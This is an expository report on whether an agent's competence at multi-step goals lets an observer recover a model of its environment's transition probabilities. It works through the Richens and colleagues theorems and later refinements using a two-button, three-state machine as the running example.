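# How capable must an agent be before its behaviour implies a model of its world?

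## What is a model of the world, and how is an agent's competence measured?

A world model is information about how an environment changes, including what each available action would do to it. Engineers build world models into some artificial agents so that the agents can simulate several courses of action before taking one. Other agents learn only a rule that links situations to actions, and have no component designed to predict anything. If such an agent acts well, must it still have a world model? If so, how well must it act, and over how wide a range of tasks?

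*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical answer for one kind of agent. If the agent comes close enough to the best possible success on enough multi-step goals, anyone who can query it can calculate from its choices roughly how its environment behaves. The main question here is how far those two conditions can be relaxed, and the answer depends on the exact definitions of "model", "goal" and "close enough".

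### The dispute over representation

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued against models in his 1991 paper "Intelligence without representation". He proposed that the world is its own best model. An agent that senses continually can get what it needs from the world instead of storing a description of it, and intelligent behaviour can emerge from loops that join perception directly to action. Kirsh's reply to Brooks, *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?* (1991), describes how such a robot works. The designer builds many small modules, each tuned to a cue that the sensors can detect easily. One module halts the robot when something looms in front of it, while others make it wander or avoid obstacles, and fixed wiring determines which module overrides which. The robot feeds, flees and wanders as if it were choosing among goals, although nothing in it predicts the effects of these behaviours. Brooks's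 target was the explicit, symbolic description of the world. Kirsh points out that the wires in these robots carry signals that vary with real edges and real movements, so on a loose enough definition the robots are full of representations. A later historical article, also titled *Intelligence without Representation*, quotes Brooks's remark that critics often took him to be advocating no representation at all.

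The opposing view is that an agent with any foresight needs a model. This is partly true by definition, since Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* defines planning as any computational process that uses a model to create or improve a policy (a rule for acting). Brooks disputed whether good behaviour needs planning. Kirsh argues that this depends on the task. He thinks present cues are enough when they determine what to do and no move does irreversible harm later. A jigsaw puzzle meets both conditions, since a piece either fits or does not, and a correct piece never spoils a later one. Present cues are not enough for making tea for guests, because the host must count the guests before filling the pot, or for taking precautions against an unseen danger or anticipating what another agent will do. These examples are persuasive but are not a proof, and Kirsh concedes that he has only intuitions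 to offer on Brooks's claim that consulting organised memory is too slow for most action. The entry *World model*, written for the field of agent foundations (the mathematical study of what agents are), goes further and holds that robustly achieving any kind of goal requires a model, but it gives no proof either. The "good regulator" theorem of 1970 seems to supply one, but it establishes much less than its reputation suggests.

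### An environment with two buttons

The example throughout is a small machine with three states, idle, open and jammed, and a display that shows the current one. It has two buttons, green and red, and the agent presses one at every step.

| Current state | Press green | Press red |
|---|---|---|
| Idle | open with probability 0.3, jammed with probability 0.7 | stays idle |
| Open | returns to idle | returns to idle |
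| Jammed | stays jammed | returns to idle |

The table describes a *controlled Markov process*, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and the probability of every possible next state for each state and action. These probabilities are called *transition probabilities*, and P(s'|s,a) is the chance that action a in state s leads next to state s'. The one that matters here is P(open | idle, green) = 0.3, or p for short. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and action. Even if the machine has jammed five times in a row, the next green press in the idle state still opens it with probability 0.3. A Markov decision process, the standard setting of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), adds a reward for each step. A controlled Markov process has no reward, so the same machine can be combined with any number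 of different goals.

Richens and colleagues assume that the environment is finite, stationary and communicating, and that it offers at least two actions. The machine meets all of these conditions. It is finite because it has three states and two buttons. It is stationary because the 0.3 never changes, as it might in a real machine whose parts wear out. An environment is communicating if, from any state, some sequence of actions has a nonzero probability of reaching any other state. A machine that could break permanently would violate this condition. The proofs rely heavily on it because, in a finite communicating environment, a suitable policy returns to any chosen state with probability 1, however long that takes. The agent can therefore always get back to idle and press green again. The environment must offer at least two actions because an agent with only one button makes no choices that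 anyone could learn from.

### What counts as a world model

For the results discussed here, a world model is an estimate P̂ of the transition probabilities with a stated bound ε on its error:

|P̂(s'|s,a) − P(s'|s,a)| ≤ ε

An estimate of 0.28 for p with ε = 0.05 is a world model of that one transition, and it places the true value between 0.23 and 0.33. With ε = 1 the bound rules out no values, because no two probabilities differ by more than 1. The definition has to allow some error. *World model* observes that an agent could not typically hold a perfect copy of its world, so requiring an exact match would exclude nearly every model of practical interest.

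Predictions one step ahead are enough to model a Markov environment, because they determine all predictions further ahead. For example, the chance that two successive green presses in the idle state both open the machine is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Multiplying one-step probabilities in this way gives the probability of any longer sequence of events under any policy.

Other fields use the term differently. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) notes that a vision researcher may judge a world model by how good its generated frames look and a reinforcement learning researcher by whether it improves performance on a task, so progress by the two standards may not be comparable. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) says the term is still ambiguous and defines it broadly as a learned representation of some aspect of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that supports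 understanding, prediction or decisions.

*A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) separates state, a description of how things are now, from dynamics, a function from the present state and an action to the next state. Someone who reads "idle" on the machine's display knows the state but may not know what the green button does. A person who has studied the table knows the dynamics, but may not know the state if they can't see the display. Researchers have often found state inside neural networks, for instance by reading the position on a game board from a network's internal activity. Richens and colleagues set that sense of "world model" aside. Their result concerns the dynamics, and this report uses the term in that sense from here on.

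A model can also be explicit or implicit. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) calls a model explicit if it is a transition function that the agent can query directly to simulate what would happen next, and implicit if it is predictive structure embedded in a policy or in learned representations, with no separate part to query. The 2025 theorem covers agents with either kind, because it concerns only what an outsider can work out from the policy. Sutton and Barto's definition is stricter in one respect, because *the agent* must be able to use the model to predict how the environment will respond. An outsider might extract an estimate that satisfies the error bound but that the agent cannot use in this way, so whether the agent "has" the model is a separate question.

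### Goals

A basic goal consists of a set of acceptable combinations of state and action, and a time at which one of them must occur. The time can be *now* (the current step), *next* (the step after it) or *eventually* (any step from the present onwards). "Now: press red", "next: open" and "eventually: jammed" are basic goals for the machine. Richens and colleagues write such goals in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events.

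A *sequential goal* is an ordered list of basic goals, which then become its sub-goals. Here is one with two:

⟨eventually: idle and press green; next: open⟩

Under the formal definition, the first time the agent satisfies an "eventually" sub-goal in a list, the next item comes into force, and if the agent fails that item it fails the whole goal. Only the first green press in the idle state counts, so the best possible chance of success is 0.3. Under the everyday meaning of "eventually", the agent could keep clearing the jam and pressing green until the machine opened, and the best possible chance of success would be 1 whatever the value of p.

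A *trial* is an occasion on which the agent takes the action of interest in the state of interest, here pressing green in the idle state. The *depth* of a sequential goal is the number of sub-goals in it. One trial with a required outcome takes two sub-goals, so a goal of three openings in three trials has depth 6, and its highest possible probability of success is 0.3³ = 0.027. Many goals in the proofs begin with an extra sub-goal that fixes the first button the agent must press, so such a goal with n trials has depth 2n + 1.

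Sequential goals can also be joined by "or" to form a *composite goal*, which the agent achieves by completing any one of the alternatives. "Exactly one opening in three trials" is a composite goal, because the opening may come first, second or third and each order needs its own list. Its depth is still 6, since depth is set by the longest list. In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) added a second measure of complexity, *width*, which is the number of alternatives. The one-opening goal has width 3, and the highest possible probability of achieving it is 3 × 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.441. Depth and width can vary independently. For example, a goal of a hundred openings in a row is very deep but has width 1.

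### Policies

Mathematically, the agent is only a *goal-conditioned policy*, a rule that takes the history so far and a goal and returns an action, or a probability for each action. Given the goal "eventually: open", a good policy for the machine presses red when the display shows "jammed" and green when it shows "idle".

The rule takes the whole history as input, not just the current state, because goals with ordered steps often require different actions in the same state. Suppose the goal is to press green in the idle state and later press red in the idle state. An agent that always presses the same button when the display reads "idle" cannot succeed, because its choice has to depend on whether it has already pressed green.

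The definition identifies an agent only by its behaviour. A lookup table, a neural network and a person following written instructions count as the same agent if they would take the same actions in the same circumstances. Richens and colleagues assume only that the agent succeeds often enough, whereas decision theorists often assume that it has consistent preferences.

### The failure rate

"Often enough" has a precise meaning. An agent has *failure rate* δ on a set of goals if, for every goal in the set,

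P(agent succeeds) ≥ (1 − δ) × (highest success probability of any policy)

With δ = 0 the agent is optimal, and with δ = 1 every agent meets the condition. Richens and colleagues apply the condition to all composite goals up to some maximum depth n. Cifuentes states it for any chosen set of goals, which makes it easier to ask how small the set could be. Both versions are worst-case conditions, so if the agent fails completely on even one goal that some policy could have achieved, δ must be 1.

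Cifuentes gives an example of what the tolerance δ permits. On a track of five positions, an agent in the middle must reach either end and then jump straight back to the centre. It succeeds with probability p_L if it goes left and p_R if it goes right. If p_L is 0.6 and p_R is 0.8, an agent that always goes left achieves three quarters of the best possible success probability, so it passes at any δ of 0.25 or more. An observer who sees it go left can therefore conclude only that p_L is at least (1 − δ) times p_R.

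The failure rate δ compares an agent's success with the best that any policy could achieve in the same environment, so an agent can have a low δ and still fail most of the time. An optimal agent pursuing three openings in a row fails 97.3 per cent of the time, but its δ on that goal is 0 because no policy does better. If the best possible probability of success on some goal is 0.02, an agent with δ = 0.5 need only reach 0.01.

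An *absolute* shortfall is the best possible success probability minus the agent's, and an absolute condition would require it to be at most some fixed amount η. The absolute and relative shortfalls are nearly equal for goals that a good agent can almost always achieve, but they can differ widely for hard goals. An agent that never succeeds at the goal with best possible success 0.02 has an absolute shortfall of only 0.02 but a relative shortfall of 100%. With η = 0.01, an agent could ignore every goal of four or more openings in a row, since 0.3⁴ is 0.0081. The relative condition is stricter because an agent with failure rate δ never falls short by more than δ in absolute terms, as no probability exceeds 1, whereas a small absolute shortfall does not limit δ.

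This strictness matters because the theorem's precision comes from long goals, which tend to have low probabilities of success. It also makes δ hard to measure. An observer needs about 300 attempts to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one success from an agent whose true success rate is 0.01. The observer must also know how often the best possible agent would have succeeded.

### Ways of being less capable

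The original theorem assumes a very capable agent, one that sees the state of its environment perfectly, never randomises, and meets the bound on every composite goal up to depth n, whatever the goal's width. Real agents fall short of this in several ways, and may fail one condition while meeting others.

An agent may handle only short goals. In the extreme case it is *myopic*, meaning it is competent only at goals that the next state settles, such as "next: open". It may handle long goals only when they are simple, with one or two alternatives instead of thousands, or it may handle only a few of the goals at a given depth and width. It may attempt every goal but fail more often, which means a larger δ. It may also do well on average but fail some goals completely, in which case no δ below 1 describes it. It may choose at random, pressing green six times in ten where a deterministic agent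 would always press it. Finally, it may be unable to tell some states apart, for example if the machine's display showed the same light for idle and for jammed.

Each of these could in principle break the link between competence and a recoverable model, but not all of them do. This report discusses them in turn after the original argument, starting with the myopic agent.

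## How does competence at many goals reveal a model?

Theorem 1 of Richens and colleagues concerns a deterministic agent in an environment of the kind described above. Suppose the agent has failure rate δ on every composite goal of depth n or less, for some n greater than 1. Its policy then determines an estimate p̂ of each transition probability p, with

|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

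The bound tightens as the goals get deeper or the agent gets more reliable. An observer can calculate p̂ from the agent's choices alone, without watching the environment.

In this statement n is the depth of the goals, but the proof is written in terms of the number of trials, m. Since n = 2m + 1, the bound becomes √( p(1 − p) / (m(1 − δ)) ). An observer who does not know p can replace p(1 − p) with its largest possible value, 0.25, which occurs at p = 0.5.

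### The counting goal

The proof makes the agent bet on a count. Suppose the machine is in the open state and the agent receives a goal with two branches:

- press green now, and then get at most k openings in m trials;
- press red now, and then get more than k openings in m trials.

A trial, as before, is a green press in the idle state. The machine starts open, and both buttons return it to idle, so the first press only commits the agent to a branch. The argument works from any starting state, but starting open keeps the commitment separate from the trials. Without the commitment, the goal would be useless to the observer, because any run of m trials contains either at most k openings or more than k, so every agent that finished the trials would succeed.

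Formally, the counting goal is a set of sequential goals joined by "or", one for each possible sequence of outcomes. Ten trials give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sequential goals, each with 21 sub-goals. If k is 3, 176 of them contain at most three openings and belong to the green branch, and the other 848 belong to the red branch.

### The best chance of success

After the first press, the agent has little left to decide. It has to keep bringing the machine back to idle and pressing green, and each green press opens the machine with probability 0.3 whatever happened before. It can ruin its chances by abandoning the trials, but it cannot improve the odds of any one of them. The number of openings, X, therefore follows the binomial distribution:

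P(X = r) = [m! / (r!(m − r)!)] × pʳ(1 − p)ᵐ⁻ʳ

The orders are mutually exclusive, so their probabilities can be added. The best chance of success is P(X ≤ k) on the green branch and P(X > k) on the red branch.

In a more complicated environment, it is less obvious that no strategy can beat the binomial sum. Richens and colleagues prove this by imagining an extra action that takes the agent straight back to the state of interest from anywhere. Adding this action cannot lower the best possible chance of success, because the agent can ignore it. With the action, the agent can always return immediately, and its best chance is exactly the binomial sum. The best chance in the original environment therefore cannot exceed this sum. The agent can achieve the same chance without the extra action, because ordinary actions also bring it back with probability 1 and the goal sets no time limit.

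For p = 0.3 and ten trials the chances are:

| k | At most k openings (green) | More than k openings (red) | Better first press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.028 | 0.972 | red |
| 1 | 0.149 | 0.851 | red |
| 2 | 0.383 | 0.617 | red |
| 3 | 0.650 | 0.350 | green |
| 4 | 0.850 | 0.150 | green |

### Finding the switching point

The observer presents the goal with k = 0, then k = 1, and so on, and notes which button the agent presses first each time. Raising k makes the green branch easier and the red branch harder. An optimal agent presses red for k = 0, 1 and 2 and switches to green at k = 3. The first k at which the agent presses green is the *switching point*, k\*.

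For an optimal agent, k\* is the median number of openings. The median of a binomial distribution lies within one of its mean, mp, so k\*/m lies within 1/m of p. In the example, k\*/m is 3/10, which happens to equal p exactly. An observer who knew only that the agent was optimal and that it switched at 3 could conclude that p lies between about 0.26 and 0.355, the range in which 3 is the median number of openings in ten trials.

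Richens and colleagues set out this procedure as Algorithm 1. It handles one transition at a time, so the observer gets the whole model by running it for all 18 of the machine's combinations of state, action and next state. Algorithm 1 tries the values of k in order, but they note that a binary search is much quicker. With 100 trials, the observer then needs about seven questions, because the proof requires only two neighbouring values of k, with the agent pressing red at the first and green at the second.

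Algorithm 1 returns (k\* − ½)/m, which is 0.25 in the example, whereas the general bound applies to k\*/m. The two estimates differ by 1/(2m), which approaches zero as m grows.

### How the failure rate blurs the switch

An agent with a positive failure rate may choose the worse branch, provided that the branch is not too much worse. By pressing green it limits its chance of success to P(X ≤ k). If it still meets its failure rate, then

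P(X ≤ k) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(X > k)

Pressing red implies the same inequality with the two sides swapped. With δ = 0.5, the agent may take any branch at least half as likely to succeed as the other. At k = 1 it must press red, because 0.149 is less than half of 0.851. At k = 2 and k = 3 it may press either, because 0.383 is more than half of 0.617 and 0.350 is more than half of 0.650. At k = 4 it must press green. The switch can therefore come at k = 2, 3 or 4, which gives an estimate of 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4.

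Such an agent need not be consistent. It could press green at k = 2 and red at k = 3. The argument still holds because the observer stops at the first green press and uses only that press and the red press just before it.

The same calculation for other failure rates and for 100 trials gives these ranges for p = 0.3:

| Failure rate δ | Possible k\* in 10 trials | Possible k\* in 100 trials |
|---|---|---|
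| 0 | 3 | 30 |
| 0.5 | 2 to 4 | 28 to 32 |
| 0.9 | 1 to 5 | 24 to 36 |
| 0.99 | 0 to 7 | 20 to 41 |

With ten trials and a failure rate of δ = 0.99, the estimate could be anything from 0 to 0.7, so it is nearly worthless. With 100 trials and the same failure rate, it must lie between 0.20 and 0.41. The range of possible counts grows more slowly than the number of trials, so the error in the estimated probability falls as trials are added.

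### From the switching point to the error bound

To cover every p, m and δ at once, the proof needs a limit on how far k\* can lie from the mean. Using the fact that the two branches' chances add up to 1, the inequalities on either side of the switch simplify to

P(X ≤ k\*) ≥ (1 − δ)/(2 − δ) and P(X ≥ k\*) ≥ (1 − δ)/(2 − δ)

When δ = 0, the right-hand side is one half, and the two conditions together define the median. When δ = 0.5, the right-hand side is one third, so the switching point still cannot lie far into either tail of the distribution, where the remaining probability would be too small.

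The one-sided Chebyshev inequality turns this into a distance. For any random quantity with a finite variance, the probability of a value t or more standard deviations above the mean is at most 1/(1 + t²), and the same limit applies below the mean. If k\* lies t standard deviations above the mean, then

(1 − δ)/(2 − δ) ≤ P(X ≥ k\*) ≤ 1/(1 + t²)

Rearranging gives t² ≤ 1/(1 − δ). The standard deviation of X is √(mp(1 − p)), so k\* lies within √(mp(1 − p)/(1 − δ)) of mp. Dividing by m gives the bound on the estimate, and substituting m = (n − 1)/2 gives Theorem 1.

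For ten trials with p = 0.3 and δ = 0.5, the bound is 0.205, but the table shows that the largest error the agent could cause is 0.1. Some slack is expected because Chebyshev's inequality holds for every distribution with the same mean and variance as the binomial.

The bound is zero when p is 0 or 1. If the green button could never open the machine, the branch "more than k openings" would be impossible for every k. Any agent with δ below 1 would then have to press green from k = 0 onwards, and the estimate would be exactly 0. However, an estimate of 0 does not show that a transition is impossible, because with ten trials an optimal agent also presses green from k = 0 onwards for every p below about 0.067.

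### Exchanging reliability for depth

The bound depends on n and δ only through the product (n − 1)(1 − δ), so greater depth can make up for a higher failure rate. For p = 0.5, guaranteeing an error of at most 0.05 takes goals of the following depths:

| Failure rate δ | Trials | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 201 |
| 0.5 | 200 | 401 |
| 0.9 | 1,000 | 2,001 |
| 0.99 | 10,000 | 20,001 |

Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent must have learned a highly accurate model to achieve long-horizon goals, even if its failure rate is close to 1. This is because a model error too small to affect short goals can cause a large shortfall on long ones. Suppose an agent chooses its first press as if p were 0.35 when p is really 0.3, and otherwise acts perfectly. With ten trials the mistake makes no difference, because the median is 3 for both values. With 100 trials the agent switches at 35 instead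 of 30. When k is 34, it chooses the branch that needs more than 34 openings, which has a 0.163 chance of success, over the other branch, which has a 0.837 chance. Its shortfall on that goal is about 81 per cent. With 1,000 trials the worst shortfall exceeds 99.9 per cent. A fixed limit on δ therefore rules out this error once the goals are deep enough.

This also means that the agent in the last row of the table must be careful. With δ = 0.99 at depth 20,001, it still achieves at least 1 per cent of the best possible success on goals that involve 10,000 trials. If it had the same independent chance of spoiling each trial, for example by pressing the wrong button, that chance could be at most about one in 2,200.

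In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) use a similar argument to challenge the idea that an agent's failure rate stays fixed at every depth. They take a goal on which an agent falls short of the best possible success rate and require the agent to complete it N times, returning to the starting state in between. If each repetition achieves at most 90 per cent of the best possible rate, seven repetitions achieve less than 48 per cent, and enough repetitions push the shortfall above any chosen δ below 1. Their proposition covers suboptimal deterministic agents that choose actions from the current state and goal alone.

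That restriction makes the formal result weaker than it looks. An agent that ignores history fails completely even at the depth-2 goal of pressing green in the idle state and later pressing red there. The multiplication is more informative because it applies to any agent that is equally imperfect at every repetition. Such an agent cannot move down the table by attempting longer goals at a constant δ, because it must become more reliable at each part to keep δ fixed as the depth grows.

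Theorem 1 is unaffected, since it requires the failure rate to hold only up to a stated depth.

### A logarithm in place of 1/(1 − δ)

For very unreliable agents, the published depths are much larger than necessary. Replacing Chebyshev's inequality with Hoeffding's, a standard result about sums of independent bounded quantities, would reduce them. Richens and colleagues do not do this, but it changes only the last part of their proof. For m independent trials with success probability p, the probability that the observed proportion of successes exceeds p by ε or more is at most exp(−2mε²), which shrinks exponentially with m. The same bound applies to falling below p by ε or more.

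If k\*/m differs from p by ε, the condition on the tails now gives

(1 − δ)/(2 − δ) ≤ exp(−2mε²)

Taking logarithms and substituting m = (n − 1)/2 gives

|k\*/m − p| ≤ √( ln(1 + 1/(1 − δ)) / (n − 1) )

where ln is the natural logarithm. The factor 1/(1 − δ) is now inside the logarithm. For p = 0.5 and an error of 0.05, the two bounds compare as follows:

| Failure rate δ | Depth by Theorem 1 | Depth by Hoeffding's inequality |
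|---|---|---|
| 0 | 201 | 279 |
| 0.5 | 401 | 441 |
| 0.9 | 2,001 | 961 |
| 0.99 | 20,001 | 1,849 |

Under Theorem 1, dividing 1 − δ by ten multiplies the required depth by about ten. Under the Hoeffding bound, it adds about 920 to the required depth once δ is close to 1. At δ = 0.99 and p = 0.5, Chebyshev's inequality allows k\* to lie up to ten standard deviations from the mean, while Hoeffding's allows about three. The true limit is about 2.3 according to the normal approximation.

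Chebyshev's bound is still the smaller one for reliable agents. At p = 0.5 it is smaller until δ reaches about 0.6, and for p nearer 0 or 1 it stays smaller up to a higher δ, because this form of Hoeffding's inequality does not use the lower variance there. Both bounds hold, so an observer can use whichever is smaller. Cifuentes's proof for agents that randomise uses a related exponential tail bound that does depend on the variance. In that result δ also enters through a logarithm, but it must be below one half.

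### Nearly optimal agents

The general bound is also pessimistic for an optimal agent. Such an agent's switching point is the median, which is within 1 of mp, so 20 trials are enough to guarantee an error of at most 0.05. This requires a depth of 41, instead of the 201 given by the general bound.

Richens and colleagues derive a sharper estimate for agents that are close to optimal, using the normal distribution as an approximation to the binomial. When δ is small, the switching point must lie where the cumulative probability is within about δ/4 of one half. The distribution is at its densest there, so a small change in probability corresponds to a small change in the count. The resulting error is approximately

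δ × √( πp(1 − p) / (8m) ) + a term of order 1/m

The 1/m term accounts for the spacing between possible values of k and the error of the normal approximation. With the paper's constants, it is about 3/m. For p = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and m = 100 trials, the δ term is about 0.003 and the 1/m term is at most about 0.03, compared with a general bound of 0.053. The approximation requires mp(1 − p) to be large, so it does not apply to short goals or very rare transitions. Where it applies, the error is of order δ/√n plus 1/n. Doubling the depth of an optimal agent's goals therefore halves the estimated error, whereas the general bound falls only by a factor of √2.

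Lu and colleagues reach order 1/n by a different route, with goals that ask for an exact count. The agent declares whether it will get exactly r openings or exactly r + 1. The second outcome is more likely than the first when p is greater than (r + 1)/(m + 1), so each choice by an optimal agent places p above or below a known threshold. For δ below 0.5, they obtain

|p̂ − p| ≤ 1 / (2(m + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δp(1 − p) / (1 − 2δ)

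With 100 trials, p = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, this bound is about 0.008, against 0.050 from the general bound of Theorem 1. However, its δ term does not contain m, so extra depth never removes it. Neighbouring counts near the middle of the distribution are almost equally likely, and with more trials there are more such pairs for a slightly unreliable agent to confuse. The counting goal avoids this problem by adding up all the outcomes on each side of k. At δ = 0.1 and p = 0.5, Theorem 1 gives the smaller bound from about 250 trials onwards. *World Models in Pieces* also makes its comparison with the general bound, not the sharper estimate for small δ, whose error goes to zero as the depth increases.

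### How many goals the proof uses

Theorem 1 assumes competence at every composite goal up to depth n. The machine has six combinations of state and button, which form 64 possible sets. Each set can be due now, next or eventually, which makes 192 basic goals, including impossible ones. These form 192² = 36,864 ordered pairs, and "or" can join any selection of those pairs, so there are about 2³⁶⁸⁶⁴ ways to write a composite goal of depth 2. Cifuentes points out that the number grows doubly exponentially with depth, meaning that the exponent itself grows exponentially.

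Richens and colleagues note that their proof needs the failure rate to hold on only a small subset of the goals, which they describe as n simple composite goals, where n is the number of trials in their proof. These are the counting goals for a single transition, one for each value of k. No goal is needed for k = m, because more than m openings in m trials is impossible. Ten counting goals are enough to estimate p from ten trials, and 180 are enough for all 18 of the machine's transition probabilities. Even if the agent failed at every other goal, the observer would recover the same model with the same guarantee.

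Richens and colleagues expect that many other subsets would also work. They suggest that training on a modest set of tasks might therefore force an agent to learn a model that could in principle support any other task. For agents that meet the failure rate on the right tasks, the proof supports the claim that a modest set is enough to force an agent to learn a model, but not the claim that this model could support any other task.

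The small number of counting goals is also a little misleading, because each goal joins many alternatives. There are 1,024 for ten trials and about 10³⁰ for 100 trials. Cifuentes later showed that goals with only two alternatives are enough.

Reducing the depth is harder. The shortest counting goal has one trial and a depth of 3. An optimal agent's choice on it shows only whether p is above or below one half. At depth 1, there is no room for a trial after the declaration, and the bound in Theorem 1 involves division by zero.

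## Does an agent that looks one step ahead need a model?

The lack of a bound at depth 1 could mean that agents that look only one step ahead need no model, or only that the proof of Theorem 1 doesn't cover them. Richens and colleagues settle the question with Theorem 2, which is about a myopic agent that is optimal at every goal of the form "next: one of these states". Whatever this agent does, its policy places no useful bound on any single transition probability, which could still be anything from 0 to 1.

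### The proof

Joining myopic goals with "or" makes them no more complex. The goal "next: open, or next: jammed" is the same as "next: open or jammed", so every myopic goal amounts to a set of acceptable next states. An optimal agent presses the button most likely to lead to a state in this set. It needs only a table listing the best button for each present state and each set of next states. For the machine, this table has 24 entries, six of which are trivial because their set contains no states or all three.

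The next step in the proof is to find environments that fit a given table. Suppose that in each state, all buttons have the same effects. No press is better than any other, so every table is optimal, including the one the observer read off the agent. This holds whatever probability the buttons share, so the observer cannot rule out any value of p.

### Does the proof depend on identical buttons?

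An observer might know that the buttons differ. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) assumes that at least one choice of action makes a difference somewhere in the environment. This would exclude the environment used in the proof, but the observer still could not infer a model from the agent's behaviour. Richens and colleagues do not give the argument for this, which is short.

Start with the real machine and suppose that it ignores the button 99 per cent of the time when idle, moving to a fixed state instead. The other 1 per cent of the time it behaves normally. Ignoring the button adds the same amount to the chances of success from green and from red, so the better button for each goal stays the same. The transition probabilities, however, change almost completely:

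| Machine | Press green when idle | Press red when idle |
|---|---|---|
| Real machine | open 0.3, jammed 0.7 | idle 1 |
| Usually opens | open 0.993, jammed 0.007 | open 0.99, idle 0.01 |
| Usually jams | open 0.003, jammed 0.997 | jammed 0.99, idle 0.01 |

In all three machines, green is strictly better for "next: open", "next: jammed" and "next: open or jammed", and red is strictly better for the other three non-trivial goals. So an optimal myopic agent behaves the same way in all three, although p is 0.3 in the first, 0.993 in the second and 0.003 in the third. Making the machine ignore the button even more often brings p as close to 0 or 1 as desired.

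### Rankings without magnitudes

Suppose that button A gives heads with probability 0.9 and button B gives heads with probability 0.2. A myopic agent presses A when its goal is heads and B when its goal is tails. It would do the same if the probabilities were 0.51 and 0.49. Its choices therefore show that A is at least as likely as B to give heads, but not how large the difference is. This is an inference from Theorem 2, not a published result.

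With more buttons, even the ranking is incomplete. If four buttons give heads with probabilities 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2, the agent presses the first for heads and the last for tails. It never presses the middle two, so the observer cannot tell which of them is more likely to give heads.

The missing magnitudes matter when the agent must compare different events, such as getting three heads in a row with A and getting one head with B. If the chance of heads is 0.9 for A and 0.2 for B, A is the better choice, because three heads in a row with A has a chance of 0.729. If the chances are 0.51 and 0.49, B is better, because three heads in a row with A has a chance of only about 0.13. A table of best single presses does not contain enough information to make this choice.

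Theorem 2 concerns what an observer can learn from an agent's choices. Some agents also compute a *Q-value* for each action, an estimate of how well the agent will do if it takes that action first. If success counts as 1 and failure as 0, an accurate Q-value for pressing A with the goal "next: heads" is 0.9, the transition probability. An observer who could read the Q-values could extract a model even from a myopic agent. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) develops this approach for agents trained on many goals. Its hypothesis is that a rich enough set of goals leads a value-based agent to learn a unique model, which is accurate to the extent that the Q-values are.

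### How much information a ranking contains

Richens and colleagues conclude that no procedure can even partially determine the transition probabilities from a myopic agent's policy. This is true of each probability separately, but the policy does partially determine them together, because if the agent chooses A to get heads, B cannot be more likely than A to give heads.

Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, measure how much an optimal policy reveals about its environment. An observer initially considers all possible sets of transition probabilities equally likely, then learns which policy is optimal for one particular reward. The policy is deterministic and depends only on the current state, so an environment with three states and two actions has eight possible policies. Swapping the effects of the two actions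 in some of the states changes which policy is optimal, so each policy is optimal in an equal share of the possible environments. Learning which one is optimal therefore rules out seven eighths of the possible environments, which is 3 bits of information. In general, the number of bits is the number of states multiplied by the base-2 logarithm of the number of actions.

The result holds for an agent that maximises its reward over a single step, provided it could start in any state. Rewarding the agent for reaching "open" at the next step is equivalent to giving it the goal "next: open", so its choices on this one goal carry 3 bits of information.

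A similar symmetry argument applies to an agent that is optimal at every myopic goal. In each state, each of the three possible outcomes is more likely under one button than the other. The same button cannot make all three more likely, because each button's probabilities add up to 1. That leaves six patterns per state and 216 policies in total, so identifying the agent's policy takes about 7.75 bits. By comparison, specifying all the transition probabilities in steps of 0.01 would take about 74 bits.

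Harwood and colleagues also find that a policy that is optimal for one reward carries the same 3 bits whether the agent adds up its reward over one step, over a hundred steps or for ever. Looking further ahead therefore does not increase the information in a policy unless the agent is also competent at more goals.

### What one trial adds

In the shortest counting goal, which has depth 3, the agent starts from the open state and can choose either of these:

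- press green now, and then fail to open the machine at the next trial;
- press red now, and then open it at the next trial.

The first branch succeeds with probability 1 − p and the second with probability p. Since p is 0.3, an optimal agent presses green, and the observer learns that p is at most 0.5.

Comparing p with 1 − p puts a bound on p because the two add up to 1, so the larger must be at least one half. When a myopic agent compares A with B, the two probabilities of heads can add up to anything between 0 and 2, and the comparison shows only which is larger.

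An observer who guesses that p is 0.5 without consulting the agent is wrong by at most 0.5. If an optimal agent then presses green in one trial, the observer learns that p is at most 0.5 and can guess 0.25, which is wrong by at most 0.25. A suboptimal agent's choice can also narrow the range. If the agent has failure rate δ, pressing green shows that p is at most 1/(2 − δ), which is two thirds when δ = 0.5.

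Nayebi calls the case n = 1 "purely myopic" and writes that it does not require accurate world modelling. But his n counts trials, so this case is the depth-3 goal just described, not a myopic goal in the sense of Theorem 2. One trial does not require an accurate model, but the agent must still choose correctly between p and 1 − p.

Each additional trial gives the observer more thresholds to compare with p. The following table shows the values of p at which an optimal agent changes its choice on some counting goal, and what the observer can infer from its choices when p = 0.3.

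| Trials | Depth | Thresholds | Range for p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.293, 0.707 | 0.293 to 0.707 |
| 3 | 7 | 0.206, 0.5, 0.794 | 0.206 to 0.5 |
| 4 | 9 | 0.159, 0.386, 0.614, 0.841 | 0.159 to 0.386 |

With two trials, for example, "no openings" and "at least one opening" are equally likely when (1 − p)² is one half, which gives a threshold of 0.293. With m trials there are m thresholds, spaced about 1/m apart except near 0 and 1. An agent that is optimal at depth 9 is also optimal for the shorter goals, so the observer can combine the rows and place p between 0.293 and 0.386.

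### Betting against known odds

An older method for finding out how likely someone thinks an event is uses a choice between two bets. For example, an experimenter offers a person either a prize if it rains tomorrow or the same prize if a spinning wheel stops in its red sector. If they choose the rain, the experimenter makes the red sector larger and asks again. The fraction of the wheel that is red when they switch is their probability of rain. Nayebi describes counting goals as bets and relates them to the literature on eliciting probabilities in this way, but a counting goal needs no wheel because the agent bets for or against a result in its own trials.

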